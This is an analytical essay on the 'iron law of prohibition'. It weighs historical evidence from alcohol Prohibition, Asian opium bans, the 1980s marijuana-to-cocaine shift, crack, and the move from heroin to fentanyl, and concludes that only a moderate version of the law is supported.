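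A Cato Institute post on fentanyl claims a much larger shift, with spirits and fortified wine rising from 40 percent of alcohol consumption to almost 90 percent. Levine and Reinarman's figures don't support that. Even if all the wine was fortified, wine and spirits together supplied 79 percent of the alcohol in 1925 and 73 percent in 1930. The higher number may come from spending, which Thornton's chart of the shift to spirits measures.

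The mix of drinks had changed even more before Prohibition, without a national ban. In 1850, spirits supplied 92 percent of Americans' alcohol, and beer then gained on them for about sixty years. Transport costs had helped to make spirits so common. Aaron and Musto quote an account of the early western settlements, where a packhorse could carry four bushels of grain, or the whiskey distilled from 24. The freight argument therefore applies to a legal trade too, and spirits can have a high share without policing.

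The figures fit the iron law less well within the Prohibition years. The Bureau of Prohibition's annual budget rose from $4.4 million to $13.4 million during the 1920s, so by Cowan's wording, spirits should have kept gaining on beer. Warburton estimates that between 1921 and 1929, consumption per person rose 520 percent for spirits and 463 percent for beer. Spirits therefore gained only about 10 percent on beer over eight years, and their share of all alcohol slipped between 1925 and 1930. The bureau was certainly corrupt, and a defender of the iron law could reply that this canceled out the larger budget. Still, nearly all of the change seems to have come with the ban itself rather than with tougher enforcement. That is roughly what the price formula predicts if the first dollar of added cost matters most.

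### Whether the drinks themselves became stronger

A move from beer to whiskey raises the average strength of what people drink even if neither drink gets stronger. Thornton also claims that individual drinks got stronger, and writes that most estimates put their potency at 150 percent or more of the level before or after Prohibition. That is a rise of at least 50 percent, not 150 percent, so a 5 percent beer would become at least a 7.5 percent beer.

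There is little evidence even for the smaller claim. Thornton's note for "most estimates" cites one popular history, Henry Lee's *How Dry We Were* (1963), for beer of 19 percent alcohol and spirits of 85 percent. Ordinary brewing doesn't produce 19 percent beer, so someone had probably added spirits to it. And people don't necessarily drink liquor at the strength at which it was distilled. Fisher reports a calculation in which the economist Herman Feldman assumed that bootleggers watered down diverted industrial alcohol to make whiskey of about 50 percent, which is close to normal strength.

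Fisher also repeated a claim that one part of bootleg liquor would make a person as drunk as ten parts of the older kind. Higher alcohol content can't explain this, since pure alcohol is only about twice as strong as 45 percent whiskey. Fisher attributed the effect partly to poisons. Some bootleg drinks were surely very strong, but there is no good evidence that typical bootleg whiskey was.

### Other explanations for the fall of beer

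Restrictions on alcohol began before 1920. Boston University's *The 100th Anniversary of Prohibition Reminds Us That Bans Rarely Work* recounts that more local bans took effect during the First World War to save grain. Congress also raised the tax on spirits from $1.10 a gallon to $6.40 between 1917 and 1919. But these measures hardly changed the mix of beer and spirits. In the Ohio State series, alcohol from beer fell by 27 percent between 1911–15 and 1916–19 and alcohol from spirits fell by 19 percent, so the share from spirits rose only from 37 to 39 percent, before its later jump to 60 percent or more.

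Another possibility is that breweries were easier to find than stills. A still fits in a kitchen, while a commercial brewery needs large vats and frequent deliveries. This explanation also depends on hiding, but of the equipment rather than the drink. Smuggling from Canada helps to separate the two explanations, because American police couldn't raid Canadian breweries. *Enforcement*, a chapter in the 1931 report of the Wickersham Commission, the federal inquiry into Prohibition, found that whiskey made up most of the illegal imports, although "a considerable quantity of beer" also came from Canada. That favors the explanation that beer's bulk made it harder to hide. But even legal beer is expensive to ship relative to its value, so some of the difference would have existed without any police.

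Beer also goes stale, while whiskey keeps for years, so a bootlegger who had to leave a load in a barn until the police lost interest would prefer whiskey. Spoilage would favor spirits even if beer took up no more space per dose of alcohol, and the consumption figures can't separate the effect of spoilage from that of bulk.

The law's exemptions gave spirits a further advantage. Industrial alcohol stayed legal because factories needed it, and production of one type, specially denatured alcohol, rose from about 5 million gallons in 1914 to almost 35 million in 1925. Bootleggers could divert it without running a still. Doctors could also prescribe liquor, and sales of medicinal alcohol grew by 400 percent between 1923 and 1931. Beer had a smaller loophole, since sellers could add alcohol to legal near beer. Diverted alcohol was readily available and already concentrated, so bootleggers would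 have wanted it even if beer had been easy to hide. But if it made up only about a fifth of all spirits, as Fox estimated, it can't be the whole explanation.

The most serious difficulty is that the mix of drinkers changed. Aaron and Musto report that the working class cut its drinking most, perhaps by half, because it could no longer afford alcohol. Levine and Reinarman find that spirits gained especially among the middle class, and trace the fashion for martinis partly to these years. Fisher calculated that a family of five in the poorer four-fifths of the population had about $117 a year left after necessities. At 80 cents a quart, all of it would have bought less than three quarts of beer a week.

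Many beer drinkers may therefore have quit rather than switched to whiskey. That would still be an effect of the ban, and the higher cost of hiding beer probably contributed to it, but Cowan described a switch to stronger drinks.

### Wine, which people could make at home

Wine is a useful test of the iron law because Prohibition was lenient about it. Home brewing and home distilling were illegal, but the regulations allowed people to make 200 gallons of "non-intoxicating fruit juices" for their own use. Grape juice ferments easily, and a household that made its own wine didn't have to smuggle anything. Growers could legally ship the grapes, the bulky part of the trade, by rail.

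If weaker drinks did worse because they were harder to hide, wine should have done better than beer, and it did. Warburton's figures imply that in 1921, early in the ban, wine consumption was around 80 percent of its prewar level, while spirits were below 20 percent and beer was at about 5 percent. Some of that wine may have come from private cellars, but existing stocks alone can't explain why wine consumption doubled between 1921 and 1929.

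Grape figures support a rise in wine drinking, but the size of the rise is disputed. American growers shipped 41,310 carloads of grapes in 1920 and 80,421 in 1925, and California's wine-grape acreage grew from 97,000 before 1919 to about 174,000 in 1926. Fox concluded from such figures that wine drinking had tripled. In a reply that Fisher also prints, supporters of Prohibition pointed out that most of the extra grapes were raisin and table varieties and that exports had grown. They added that the wine-grape harvest rose only from 375,000 tons in 1920 to 473,000 in 1927. But these harvest figures start after the ban began, and people can also make wine from table and raisin grapes. Warburton's figure of 65 percent lies between the two positions.

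Wine is stronger than beer, so its growth also fits the simpler explanation that everyone switched to stronger drinks. Hard cider would be a better test because it is weaker than wine and just as easy to make at home, but Fox didn't try to estimate it. Wine does still show that a drink much weaker than whiskey could grow by a larger percentage than whiskey did when people had little need to hide it.

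### Finland and Australia

Finland banned alcohol from 1919 to 1932, and the usual story is that smuggled spirits displaced beer there. This is an appealing test case because the smugglers bought from countries where brewing and distilling were both legal, so the visibility of Finnish breweries would not explain why they chose spirits. But smuggled spirits show a shift only if Finns had previously got much of their alcohol from beer. If Finns already drank mostly spirits, smugglers would have brought spirits anyway. Without figures for each drink before, during and after the ban, like those for the United States, the Finnish case adds little.

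Australia, by contrast, restricted alcohol in the early twentieth century without banning it. Levine and Reinarman cite research by Robin Room finding that a series of controls there substantially reduced the drinking of spirits. A government that licenses the trade can tax strong drink more heavily than weak drink, or make it harder to buy. Under a ban it can do neither, and sellers have a reason to prefer spirits, which cost less to hide and move for the same amount of alcohol.

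## Did drug bans replace opium with heroin and marijuana with cocaine?

Opium also allows a comparison of licensing and banning, because Asian governments taxed and licensed it for decades before outlawing it. In the early twentieth century, every country in Southeast Asia except the Philippines had a government opium monopoly or franchise, according to Suwanwela and Poshyachinda in the United Nations' *Bulletin on Narcotics* (1986). Hong Kong and Singapore banned opium in 1946, Thailand in 1959 and Burma in 1965. Heroin, made from the morphine in opium, later became the main illegal opiate in most of these places.

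### From opium to heroin in Asia

The best-known argument that the bans caused this change is Joseph Westermeyer's "The Pro-Heroin Effects of Anti-Opium Laws in Asia" (1976). Westermeyer, an American psychiatrist who had worked in Laos, compared Hong Kong, Thailand and Laos. He reported that in all three, heroin appeared soon after an anti-opium law and overtook opium within about a decade. Suwanwela and Poshyachinda cite the paper for the claim that heroin use rose "within a year or two" of the bans in many countries. Traver (1992), in *Opium to Heroin*, calls the paper the clearest statement of a view found in most accounts of the change.

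The evidence is weaker than its influence suggests. Traver notes that Westermeyer's Hong Kong findings came from a study in the 1971–72 annual report of a society that treated addicts. Because those people were in treatment 25 years after the ban, studying them shows little about who switched drugs in the 1940s.

The date of the Laotian ban is also uncertain. Suwanwela and Poshyachinda give 1959, but heroin use in Laos seems to have begun only around 1972. Laos passed a stricter narcotics law in 1971, which fits Westermeyer's account much better. But opiate producers in Burma, Laos and Thailand had already expanded in the 1960s, partly to meet foreign demand, so heroin might have reached Laotian users even without a ban.

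Westermeyer's explanation is plausible because opium is hard to use in secret. A smoker lies down with a lamp and a long pipe, often for several hours, and afterwards the room and the smoker smell of opium. Opium is also bulkier than heroin. *Review of narcotics problem in Hong Kong* (1973), a British government file, gives an American estimate that an addict needed 1.7 kilograms of prepared opium or 58.5 grams of uncut heroin a year, a ratio of about 29 to 1. The file's total for all opium addicts implies a ratio closer to 11 to 1. Even at the lower ratio, heroin was much easier to hide.

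### Morphine pills in Shanxi

The best local evidence comes from Shanxi, a province in northern China where growing poppies was banned in 1908 and smoking opium in 1917. Henrietta Harrison writes in *East Asian History* (2008) that many people there took up "golden grain" pills, whose main ingredient was morphine. The pills were easier to smuggle than opium, and most users swallowed them, which left no smell. In Taigu county, officials searched every home for opium-smoking equipment, which people who swallowed the pills didn't need.

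Pills tended to be more common where enforcement was stricter. The area around the provincial capital had some of the toughest policing and became a hub of the pill trade. In the west, near a province where farmers could legally grow opium, most users kept smoking it. This is close to the comparison needed to test the moderate version of the iron law. But the pills first came by rail from the port of Tianjin, so better transport may explain why some places had more of them.

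The timing is ambiguous too. Pill sales began to grow rapidly in 1916, a year before the smoking ban, when traders were advertising the pills as a cure for ailments from chilblains to lunacy. Enforcement could still have contributed, because poppies had already been banned for eight years.

Harrison also gives reasons that have little to do with the police. By the 1900s, some people were eating opium mixed with brown sugar because they had no time to smoke it, so there was already demand for a quicker drug. The pills looked modern and attracted young people who had never smoked opium. Many richer smokers quit as opposition to opium became a mark of patriotism and good standing.

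Total drug use seems to have fallen. A local diarist had thought that 70 to 80 percent of his village smoked opium. In 1929, when a heroin compound was the most popular drug, he estimated that 30 to 40 percent used drugs. These figures are unreliable, as Harrison warns, but they resemble the pattern under American Prohibition, where the stronger product took a larger share of a smaller market.

### Heroin before the ban in Hong Kong

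In Hong Kong, heroin use was growing while opium was still legal. Before the Japanese occupation in the Second World War, residents could smoke opium at home if they bought it from the government. According to Traver, the number of people imprisoned for heroin offenses rose from 1,132 in 1938 to 2,114 in 1939, while the number for opium offenses rose only from 2,364 to 2,903. These increases may simply reflect more policing, but the figures show that the colony had a sizable heroin trade before it banned opium.

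A defender of the iron law could fairly answer that a high tax made legal opium easy for heroin dealers to undercut, but a tax is different from a ban. Heroin was also easy to get for reasons unrelated to Hong Kong's laws. In 1927–28, a single Dutch company shipped 3,000 kilograms of heroin, half the world's supply, to the Far East without breaking Dutch law.

In Shanghai, heroin was 60 percent cheaper than an equivalent dose of opium, and the city's council reported in 1934 that more people used heroin than smoked opium. Alfred McCoy's *The Politics of Heroin in Southeast Asia* (1972) describes how the Green Gang, a criminal syndicate, bought raw opium by the ton in distant Sichuan, shipped it down the Yangtze and refined it in Shanghai. If the gang's main problem had been hiding its cargo on the river, refining the opium in Sichuan would have made more sense. Heroin's advantages seem to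 have been its low price and convenience for buyers.

Gang members and other refugees brought heroin to Hong Kong after the Communist victory in 1949, three years after the opium ban, so it is hard to separate the effects of the ban from those of the refugees' arrival. *Hidden Drug Abuse in Hong Kong* also reports that older immigrants from the mainland had smoked opium, while young people born in Hong Kong usually started with heroin in cigarettes. Heroin could therefore have overtaken opium partly because old opium smokers died, even if few of them switched.

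### Bans without an early switch to heroin

Singapore banned opium in the same year as Hong Kong, but the authorities there identified only four heroin users in 1972, then 110 in 1974 and 2,263 in 1975. A delay of almost thirty years is hard to explain if the ban made smokers switch to heroin. Young people in Bangkok, Jakarta and Manila had taken up heroin a few years earlier, which suggests that supply was growing across the region. Someone defending the iron law could instead blame the severe penalties for traffickers that Singapore adopted in 1973, but those applied to heroin traffickers too.

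In Burma, 74 percent of registered drug users were still addicted to opium in 1979, fourteen years after the ban, and only 13 percent to heroin. In Thailand, all but nine of the 1,382 hill-tribe addicts who entered treatment in Chiang Mai in 1977 used opium, although heroin was by far the most common drug in the country's treatment records. Suwanwela and Poshyachinda say that governments couldn't enforce the opium laws in remote rural areas. These cases fit the narrow version of the iron law, because opium survived where growers lived near users and nobody had to smuggle it far. They also fit the simpler explanation that people use whatever grows nearby.

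China after 1949 is the clearest case of a government suppressing opium without getting heroin in its place. *The Chinese government's response to drug use and HIV/AIDS* puts the number of addicts at more than 20 million in 1949. *A qualitative study of treatment-seeking heroin users in contemporary China* describes how the new Communist government closed production sites, punished offenders and forced millions of people into treatment. In 1953 the official news agency announced that drug abuse had ended. That was surely an exaggeration, but China had no known heroin epidemic for about thirty years. Trafficking returned when the country opened its economy in the 1980s, and heroin then became the main drug.

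This is strong evidence against the claim that enforcement always brings a more potent drug. It is weaker evidence against the moderate version, since few governments could control farms, borders and private life so thoroughly. The Philippines achieved something similar by less extreme means. It had an estimated 10,000 heroin addicts in the early 1970s, but after a police campaign against smugglers, only a few cases came to light from 1980 onward. The main remaining drugs were cannabis, tranquilizers and cough syrup. Cannabis is far bulkier than heroin, so the iron law predicts the opposite shift.

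Asia's later moves to heroin also had causes other than bans. Dorabjee (2015), in *The view from the trenches*, attributes the surge of the early and mid-1980s to aggressive marketing and plentiful heroin of good quality. Enforcement may still have played a role, since dealers may have promoted heroin because it was easier to move. But a rise in heroin use after an opium ban is not enough to show that the ban caused it.

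### From marijuana to cocaine

The second claim is that American interdiction in the 1980s pushed smugglers from marijuana to cocaine. Marijuana is much bulkier per user. Carpenter (1985), in *The U.S. Campaign Against International Narcotics Trafficking*, puts annual imports at about 15,000 tons of marijuana and 50 to 70 tons of cocaine. The country had more than 20 million marijuana smokers and 3 to 5 million cocaine users. By these figures, smugglers had to bring in at least 30 times as much marijuana per smoker as cocaine per user, and perhaps 75 times as much. In Reuter, Crawford and Cave's simulation, stricter interdiction also hit marijuana harder than cocaine.

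President Reagan announced a new campaign against trafficking in September 1981, and a federal task force under Vice President George Bush soon began to concentrate on southern Florida. State Department estimates seem at first to show a switch from marijuana to cocaine. Between 1983 and 1984, marijuana production fell by about 14 percent in the main foreign source countries, and by a third in Colombia, while production of coca leaf, the raw material for cocaine, rose by 37 percent.

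These percentages come from the midpoints of wide ranges. The estimate for coca leaf in 1983 ran from 66,000 to 111,000 tons. If the true figure was near the top of that range, production rose by less than 10 percent. Nearly all of the increase was in Bolivia and Peru, but Colombian smugglers could still have switched to cocaine, because they could buy coca from abroad. Marijuana production also rose in Mexico and Belize, as it would if the trade were moving to new places.

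Colombian marijuana may also have declined because Colombia destroyed more than 5,000 acres of the crop with herbicide. Marijuana fields are easy to see from the air, but this is unrelated to how much space the harvest takes up on a boat. Carpenter considers the destroyed acreage a tiny part of world supply, so eradication may not explain much of the decline either.

The timing is a bigger problem. Drug use in the United States rose sharply during the 1970s, and the country already had millions of cocaine users by the early 1980s, before interdiction became stricter. Stricter interdiction may have helped cocaine spread further, but it can't have created the market.

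Prices moved in the direction the claim predicts. According to Caulkins and Reuter, cocaine became much cheaper during the 1980s, and its price fell most sharply as its market expanded. Federal price data show that marijuana became more expensive over most of the decade. But the freight argument can't explain why cocaine got cheaper, since a smuggling charge only adds to prices. Marijuana smugglers who switched to cocaine might have lowered its price by increasing the supply, but bigger coca harvests or better smuggling methods would have had the same effect.

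Enforcement inside the United States doesn't fit the claim that drug bans replaced marijuana with cocaine well. Arrests for marijuana were stable in the 1980s, while arrests for heroin and cocaine climbed steeply until 1989. If police pressure alone determined which drugs dealers sold, this pattern should have moved them toward marijuana. However, Caulkins and Reuter think the cocaine market may have grown even faster than imprisonment in the first half of the decade. A cocaine seller could therefore have faced less risk in 1985 than in 1981, even though more sellers were in prison.

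There is better contemporary evidence that smugglers changed their routes. Carpenter, a critic of the campaign, wrote that the crackdown in southern Florida merely diverted drugs to neighboring states, and that the total amounts of marijuana, cocaine and heroin entering the country had hardly fallen. If marijuana imports held up, cocaine added to the marijuana trade more than it replaced it. Showing that interdiction caused smugglers to switch would require following the same pilots and boat crews before and after 1981 and finding out why they changed cargo.

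### Crack

Cowan wanted to explain crack, which he thought spread because it was easier to carry than powder cocaine. The chemistry gives this little support. Dealers make crack by heating powder cocaine with baking soda and water, which turns cocaine hydrochloride, a salt, into a smokable form. A gram of the pure salt makes at most about 0.9 grams of crack, so the weight falls by only about a tenth, and the active substance is still cocaine.

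Crack feels stronger than powder cocaine because smoked cocaine reaches the brain within seconds. The effect also fades sooner than it does with sniffed powder, so a gram doesn't last longer. Moving from powder to crack saves very little bulk compared with moving from opium to heroin.

The smuggling argument also applies to an earlier stage of the trade than the one that produced crack. Most cocaine crossed the border as powder, and American dealers turned it into crack close to their customers. By then the drug had passed the coast guard and customs inspectors, so making it slightly smaller didn't help smuggle it in.

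A better explanation is that crack let dealers sell cocaine to people with little money. Ten dollars' worth of cocaine had a weak effect when sniffed as powder but a short, intense one when smoked as crack, so dealers could sell single doses for $5 or $10. As cocaine prices fell, a few dollars bought more of the drug each year. On this account, crack spread because cocaine was plentiful, which is nearly the reverse of Cowan's explanation.

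Cowan's argument is more persuasive when applied to street dealing. Street sellers want a drug they can hand over quickly and easily drop or swallow when the police arrive. Crack works well for this, but so does a small packet of powder. Crack also requires a pipe and produces smoke, whereas people can sniff powder almost anywhere. In Shanxi, strict policing favored pills because users didn't have to smoke them. If American users had mainly wanted to avoid the police, we would expect them to have stayed with powder for the same reason.

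Prohibition might have encouraged crack in a different way, by keeping cocaine so expensive that users wanted the strongest possible effect for their money. This may be partly true, since legal cocaine would have cost far less. But this incentive weakened in the 1980s as prices fell, and it depends on the drug's price, not its bulk.

In October 1986, Congress set the same five-year minimum sentence for trafficking 5 grams of crack as for 500 grams of powder cocaine. Crack remained common for many years, though it should have quickly lost ground to powder if penalties per gram determined what dealers sold. This is only a rough test, because dealers could carry powder and make crack at the last moment, and most street dealers faced state laws, which often had a smaller gap between the two drugs.

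### Which claim has the best evidence

The switch from opium to heroin is the strongest of the three cases. Heroin is many times more compact than opium and much easier to use unnoticed, and in Shanxi the switch was greatest where policing was strict. The evidence supports the moderate version of the iron law, in which enforcement is one cause among several, but evidence from Singapore, China and the Philippines rules out the strong version.

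Cocaine is less bulky than marijuana, which gave smugglers a reason to switch, and relative prices moved in the direction we would expect if enforcement had caused the switch. But cocaine was already popular before the crackdown, and there is little direct evidence of why smugglers changed cargo.

The claim about crack is the weakest, even though the law got its name from it. Crack is barely more compact than powder cocaine, and dealers usually made it after the powder had crossed the border.

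## Did enforcement cause the move from heroin to fentanyl and newer opioids?

Heroin lost its market to fentanyl, a more compact drug, in the 2010s. *A Critical Review of the Social and Behavioral Contributions* (Cerdá, Krawczyk and colleagues, 2021) reports that prescription painkillers were the leading cause of American opioid deaths until heroin overtook them in 2015, and that by 2018 synthetic opioids, mainly fentanyl, were killing more people than either.

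Beletsky and Davis (2017) use the iron law to explain the moves from pills to heroin and from heroin to fentanyl. In their account, the authorities cut the supply of pills but did little to treat addiction, so people who depended on pills turned to heroin. Pressure on the heroin trade then favored fentanyl because it takes up less space. Undark quotes them as saying the harm to users was "as predictable as" it was "disastrous."

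The moves from pills to heroin and from heroin to fentanyl need separate tests because they depend on different people's choices. Patients who lose their pills look for whatever they can find and afford, and don't care how bulky it was to smuggle. Only the move to fentanyl depends on smugglers wanting a smaller load.

### From prescription pills to heroin

The best evidence on the move to heroin comes from the reformulation of OxyContin, a painkiller that Purdue Pharma introduced in 1996. The original pills contained much more of the opioid oxycodone than other painkillers, and people could tamper with them to get the whole dose at once. In August 2010, Purdue replaced them with a version that was hard to misuse in this way. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) warned that year that reformulated painkillers might push people toward heroin.

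The change took effect everywhere at once, so it should have mattered most in states where many people misused OxyContin. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) found that the states with the most misuse beforehand had the largest increases in heroin deaths afterward. It concluded that the heroin epidemic was "largely due" to the new pills. The working-paper version attributed only "a substantial share" of the increase to them. It also found less evidence that total opioid deaths fell in the most affected states, possibly because some people moved to other opioids, including fentanyl.

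Evans, Lieber and Power (2018), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, estimated that the trend in heroin deaths most likely changed in the month right after the reformulation. The heroin death rate then quadrupled in four years, while the death rate from other opioids stayed roughly flat. None of the other seven opioids that the DEA tracks had a similar drop that summer, as they should have if something else had reduced opioid use in general. The change was largest in states that had both high oxycodone use and an established heroin problem. Evans and colleagues found no fall in combined deaths from heroin and other opioids, which suggests that each death the new pills prevented was replaced by a heroin death.

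These studies are strong evidence that losing one opioid led many people to use a more dangerous one. However, the loss came from a change OxyContin's manufacturer made to its pills, not from police action, and the drug stayed legal on prescription. A police crackdown might have the same effect, but neither study tests one.

Heroin was also an unusually easy substitute in 2010. Cerdá and colleagues cite a study in which the inflation-adjusted price of a pure gram fell from $1,368 in 1993 to $688 in 2008. The price fell while heroin was illegal, as plentiful Colombian heroin pushed out Asian heroin and competed with Mexican heroin. Heroin use had started to rise in the mid-2000s, before the reformulation, so the new pills probably sped up a change that cheap heroin had already begun.

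### Crackdowns on doctors

Soliman (2025), in *Disrupting drug markets*, comes closer to testing the effect of enforcement. Between 2006 and 2014, the DEA moved to revoke the licenses of about 200 doctors who overprescribed opioids. Soliman compared their counties with counties that had no crackdown or had one later. Acting against a single doctor reduced the county's dispensing of prescription opioids by 10 percent, and nearby areas did not make up the difference.

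Heroin deaths rose by about half. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Targeted supply-side enforcement in the controlled substance market* (2025), Soliman said that the street price of diverted pills rose by perhaps 30 to 40 percent, which would have given users a reason to switch. But heroin deaths were rare to begin with, and there were about two fewer deaths from other opioids for each additional heroin death. The paper's appendix reports 0.39 more heroin deaths and 0.81 fewer deaths from other opioids per 100,000 people in the second and third years after a crackdown.

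The increase in heroin deaths is less certain than the main estimate suggests. When Soliman used a smaller comparison group of similar counties, the estimated increase was 0.30 deaths per 100,000, about a quarter of the group's average rate, and no longer statistically significant. The fall in total overdose deaths remained. Crackdowns on pharmacies had worse results. Heroin deaths rose by about 1.1 per 100,000 with no clear fall in total deaths, and other pharmacies nearby sold more opioids. These estimates are imprecise because there were only about 45 such cases.

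On the whole, Soliman's results support the idea that enforcement can push some people to a stronger drug. Soliman explains the net saving by arguing that removing a doctor cuts off potential new users as well as existing ones. People who already depend on opioids may switch to heroin, but others never start. But the data stop in 2014, so they can't show how many of those who switched to heroin later died from fentanyl.

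Other restrictions on prescribing had mixed results. In *Behavioral Responses to Supply-Side Drug Policy During the Opioid Epidemic*, Balestra, Liebert and colleagues (2021) studied databases that let doctors and officials see what a patient has already been prescribed. They found that doctors accepted fewer opioid patients, long-term users turned to heroin, and the extra heroin overdoses canceled out the benefits. But David Powell, one of the economists behind the OxyContin study, and colleagues at RAND found no substantial move to illegal drugs after 11 states tightened control of "pill mills", clinics that sell prescriptions for profit. According to a summary by Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, these laws reduced opioid shipments to practitioners by 74 percent, and deaths fell by more than expected from the drop in prescribing. The prescribing data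 cover only Medicare patients, most of whom are over 65 and perhaps less likely than younger people to turn to heroin.

Enforcement therefore contributed to the move from pills to heroin in some places, but how much it contributed depended on whose supply it cut. None of this evidence supports the claim that enforcement favors less bulky drugs, because the pills were made legally and sold in pharmacies, and users chose heroin because it was cheap and available.

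### Fentanyl's small size and low cost

Bulk could matter much more in the move from heroin to fentanyl. Daniel Ciccarone of the University of California, San Francisco, estimated that all the illegal fentanyl that entered the United States in 2016 would fit in about ten industrial barrels. Caulkins and Humphreys put annual American consumption at less than ten metric tons, which would fit in any one of the 7 million trucks and containers that cross the southern border each year. Dealers can also get fentanyl by mail.

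There is some evidence that smugglers hide fentanyl in ordinary freight. Moore, Olney and Hansen, in *Importing the Opioid Crisis*, found that states with more imports had more overdose deaths, a relationship that accounted for 14,000 to 20,000 deaths a year. They report that differences in opioid demand and job losses from foreign competition don't explain the relationship. This evidence is indirect because it comes from trade and death statistics rather than searches of cargo, but it is consistent with fentanyl being easy to hide in shipments of other goods.

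Fentanyl is also much cheaper than heroin. Caulkins and Humphreys say that a dose can cost up to 100 times less to produce. Cerdá and colleagues report that a kilogram of fentanyl costs a tenth as much wholesale as a kilogram of heroin and is 30 to 40 times as strong, so a dose costs 1/300 to 1/400 as much.

Most of that difference comes from potency. Even if the two drugs cost the same per kilogram, a dose of fentanyl would be 30 to 40 times cheaper, because a kilogram contains that many more doses. A producer would want this saving even if nobody was searching for the drug, so we can't tell from the choice of a potent drug whether cost or concealment mattered more.

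The wholesale prices can be used to estimate roughly how much of traffickers' savings comes from lower smuggling costs. Suppose that smuggling a kilogram costs the same for both drugs, and that both prices are for drugs already in the country. Smuggling a kilogram then costs at most the price of a kilogram of fentanyl, which is a tenth of the price of a kilogram of heroin. Eliminating the smuggling cost would make heroin at most 10 percent cheaper, while switching to fentanyl makes a dose more than 99 percent cheaper. On these assumptions, lower smuggling costs explain at most about a tenth of the savings.

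A defender of the iron law could object that heroin costs more per kilogram to smuggle than fentanyl, which can go by mail. This difference would account for half of the saving only if smuggling a kilogram of heroin cost about five times the sale price of a kilogram of fentanyl. That is possible, since prohibition accounted for about nine-tenths of the price of cocaine on arrival in Miami. But fentanyl's advantage would then come from a cheaper route, rather than from spreading the same smuggling cost over more doses.

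Enforcement may have made heroin expensive in another way. Poppy growers need land and workers, and they risk losing their crop to drought, pests or government eradication. Traffickers must keep stocks in case a harvest fails, and the police or other criminals can raid those stocks. A fentanyl laboratory avoids nearly all of these problems. Montero, Bourgois and Friedman (2022), in *Potency-Enhancing Synthetics in the Drug Overdose Epidemic*, agree that synthetic drugs are less bulky, but they also argue that eradication campaigns in Mexico and South America encouraged producers to move into laboratories. If so, enforcement helped bring about fentanyl because poppy fields are hard to hide, which is a different problem from hiding the heroin. This would support the moderate version of the law but not the narrow one.

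Methamphetamine is a useful comparison because it is synthetic but hardly more compact than cocaine, the plant-based drug it competes with. Caulkins and Humphreys report that its doses are about the same size as cocaine's, that it often retails for less than half as much by weight, and that it now has a larger share of the American stimulant market. Its effects last longer, so users may need fewer doses, but this reduces bulk far less than switching from heroin to fentanyl does. A synthetic drug can evidently overtake a plant-based one mainly because it is cheaper.

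Smugglers haven't behaved as if saving space was their main concern, either. As Caulkins pointed out, they press fentanyl into pills that are less than 2 percent fentanyl before crossing the border. *Shifting North American drug markets and challenges for the system of care* (Krausz, Westenberg and colleagues, 2021) describes Mexican shipments that carry fentanyl alongside heroin and cocaine, so the same traffickers still find it worthwhile to move much bulkier drugs.

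A Cato Institute post warns that if fentanyl became easy to catch, smugglers could turn to carfentanil, an elephant tranquilizer about 100 times as potent. In British Columbia, tests found carfentanil in 113 overdoses in the first half of 2021, up from 65 in all of 2020. But fentanyl remained the dominant opioid there, even though carfentanil would be far easier to hide. Smugglers seem to gain little from a more compact drug when a year's supply of fentanyl for a whole country already fits in a truck.

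### When and where fentanyl spread

Heroin had been illegal in the United States since the 1920s, but fentanyl took hold only after 2013. A ban that stayed the same for ninety years can't by itself explain why the change came when it did. Humphreys makes this objection, noting that both drugs were illegal throughout the shift. A defender of the iron law could answer that prohibition created the incentive and something else, such as new suppliers, let traffickers act on it. According to Scientific American, the internet helped dealers find fentanyl. This answer is plausible, but it means that new suppliers explain the timing, and the police need not have become any stricter.

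It is also unclear whether enforcement had become stricter. In August 2013 the Attorney General told federal prosecutors to avoid charges carrying mandatory minimum sentences against some low-level, nonviolent drug offenders. Local policing may have become stricter, so this doesn't settle the matter, but attributing fentanyl to a crackdown on heroin requires evidence that the crackdown happened.

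Enforcement had the opposite effect in an earlier outbreak, when a raid on one laboratory largely kept fentanyl, the more potent drug, off the market for several years. Investigators had linked the laboratory, in Toluca, Mexico, to a surge of overdose deaths in the Midwest between 2005 and 2007. Mexican authorities closed it in 2007, and Krausz and colleagues were surprised that no other laboratory immediately took its place. Illegal production mostly stopped across North America until China emerged as a source.

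Raids work best against a small number of producers. In May 2019, China banned the whole class of fentanyl drugs except for licensed firms. Canadian border officers seized more than 116 kilograms of fentanyl shipped directly from China in 2017 and less than 200 grams in 2019. But Chinese companies began exporting the ingredients, and gangs in Mexico and British Columbia made the fentanyl themselves.

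The ban changed where people made fentanyl more than it changed the drug itself. Krausz and colleagues say that fentanyl in British Columbia became purer because local production was so plentiful that dealers had less need to dilute it. The ban may have caused this indirectly by moving production closer to users. In the United States, fentanyl became less pure after 2023.

Fentanyl entered the illegal market on the East Coast in 2013 but on the West Coast only around 2019 (Kral, Humphrey and colleagues, 2025, *Law Enforcement Drug Seizures and Opioid-Involved Overdose Mortality*). The same federal ban applied on both coasts, and smugglers had as much reason to save space on shipments to one as to the other, but the heroin differed. Eastern dealers sold an off-white powder that was easy to mix with fentanyl, while most western dealers sold black tar heroin, which is dark and sticky. This supports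 the explanation that fentanyl spread where it could pass for what people were already buying.

Montero and colleagues also found that smugglers moved heroin and fentanyl separately, rather than replacing part of a heroin load with fentanyl, and that local wholesalers combined the two. Of 395 large seizures of powder heroin that the DEA analyzed in 2016, less than 2 percent contained any fentanyl. In Pennsylvania, no heroin or fentanyl seizure above five kilograms between 2017 and 2019 contained both drugs. Retail sellers in Philadelphia bought prefilled packets and didn't know what was in them.

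In the same years, Mexican producers were expanding their heroin business and learning to make white powder by Colombian methods. By 2014, this Mexican white powder made up 58 percent, by weight, of the wholesale heroin that the DEA analyzed. Producers would have had little reason to expand if heroin had become too bulky to smuggle. Fentanyl still largely replaced heroin, at least in Philadelphia, where only 6 of 187 street opioid samples tested in 2022 contained a significant amount of heroin. But this seems to have happened because fentanyl sold for less, not because smugglers could no longer get heroin in.

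Heroin shortages elsewhere have had different results. In Estonia, fentanyl took over after the Taliban's poppy ban disrupted supplies in the early 2000s, as the iron law would predict. In Australia, some users at first switched to other drugs after a large and lasting cut in the heroin supply in 2001. But *Opioid Use, Health and Crime*, which followed individual users for eight years, found a persistent fall in deaths that saved about one user in 48. A shortage gives dealers a chance to sell a stronger drug, but they also need someone to supply it.

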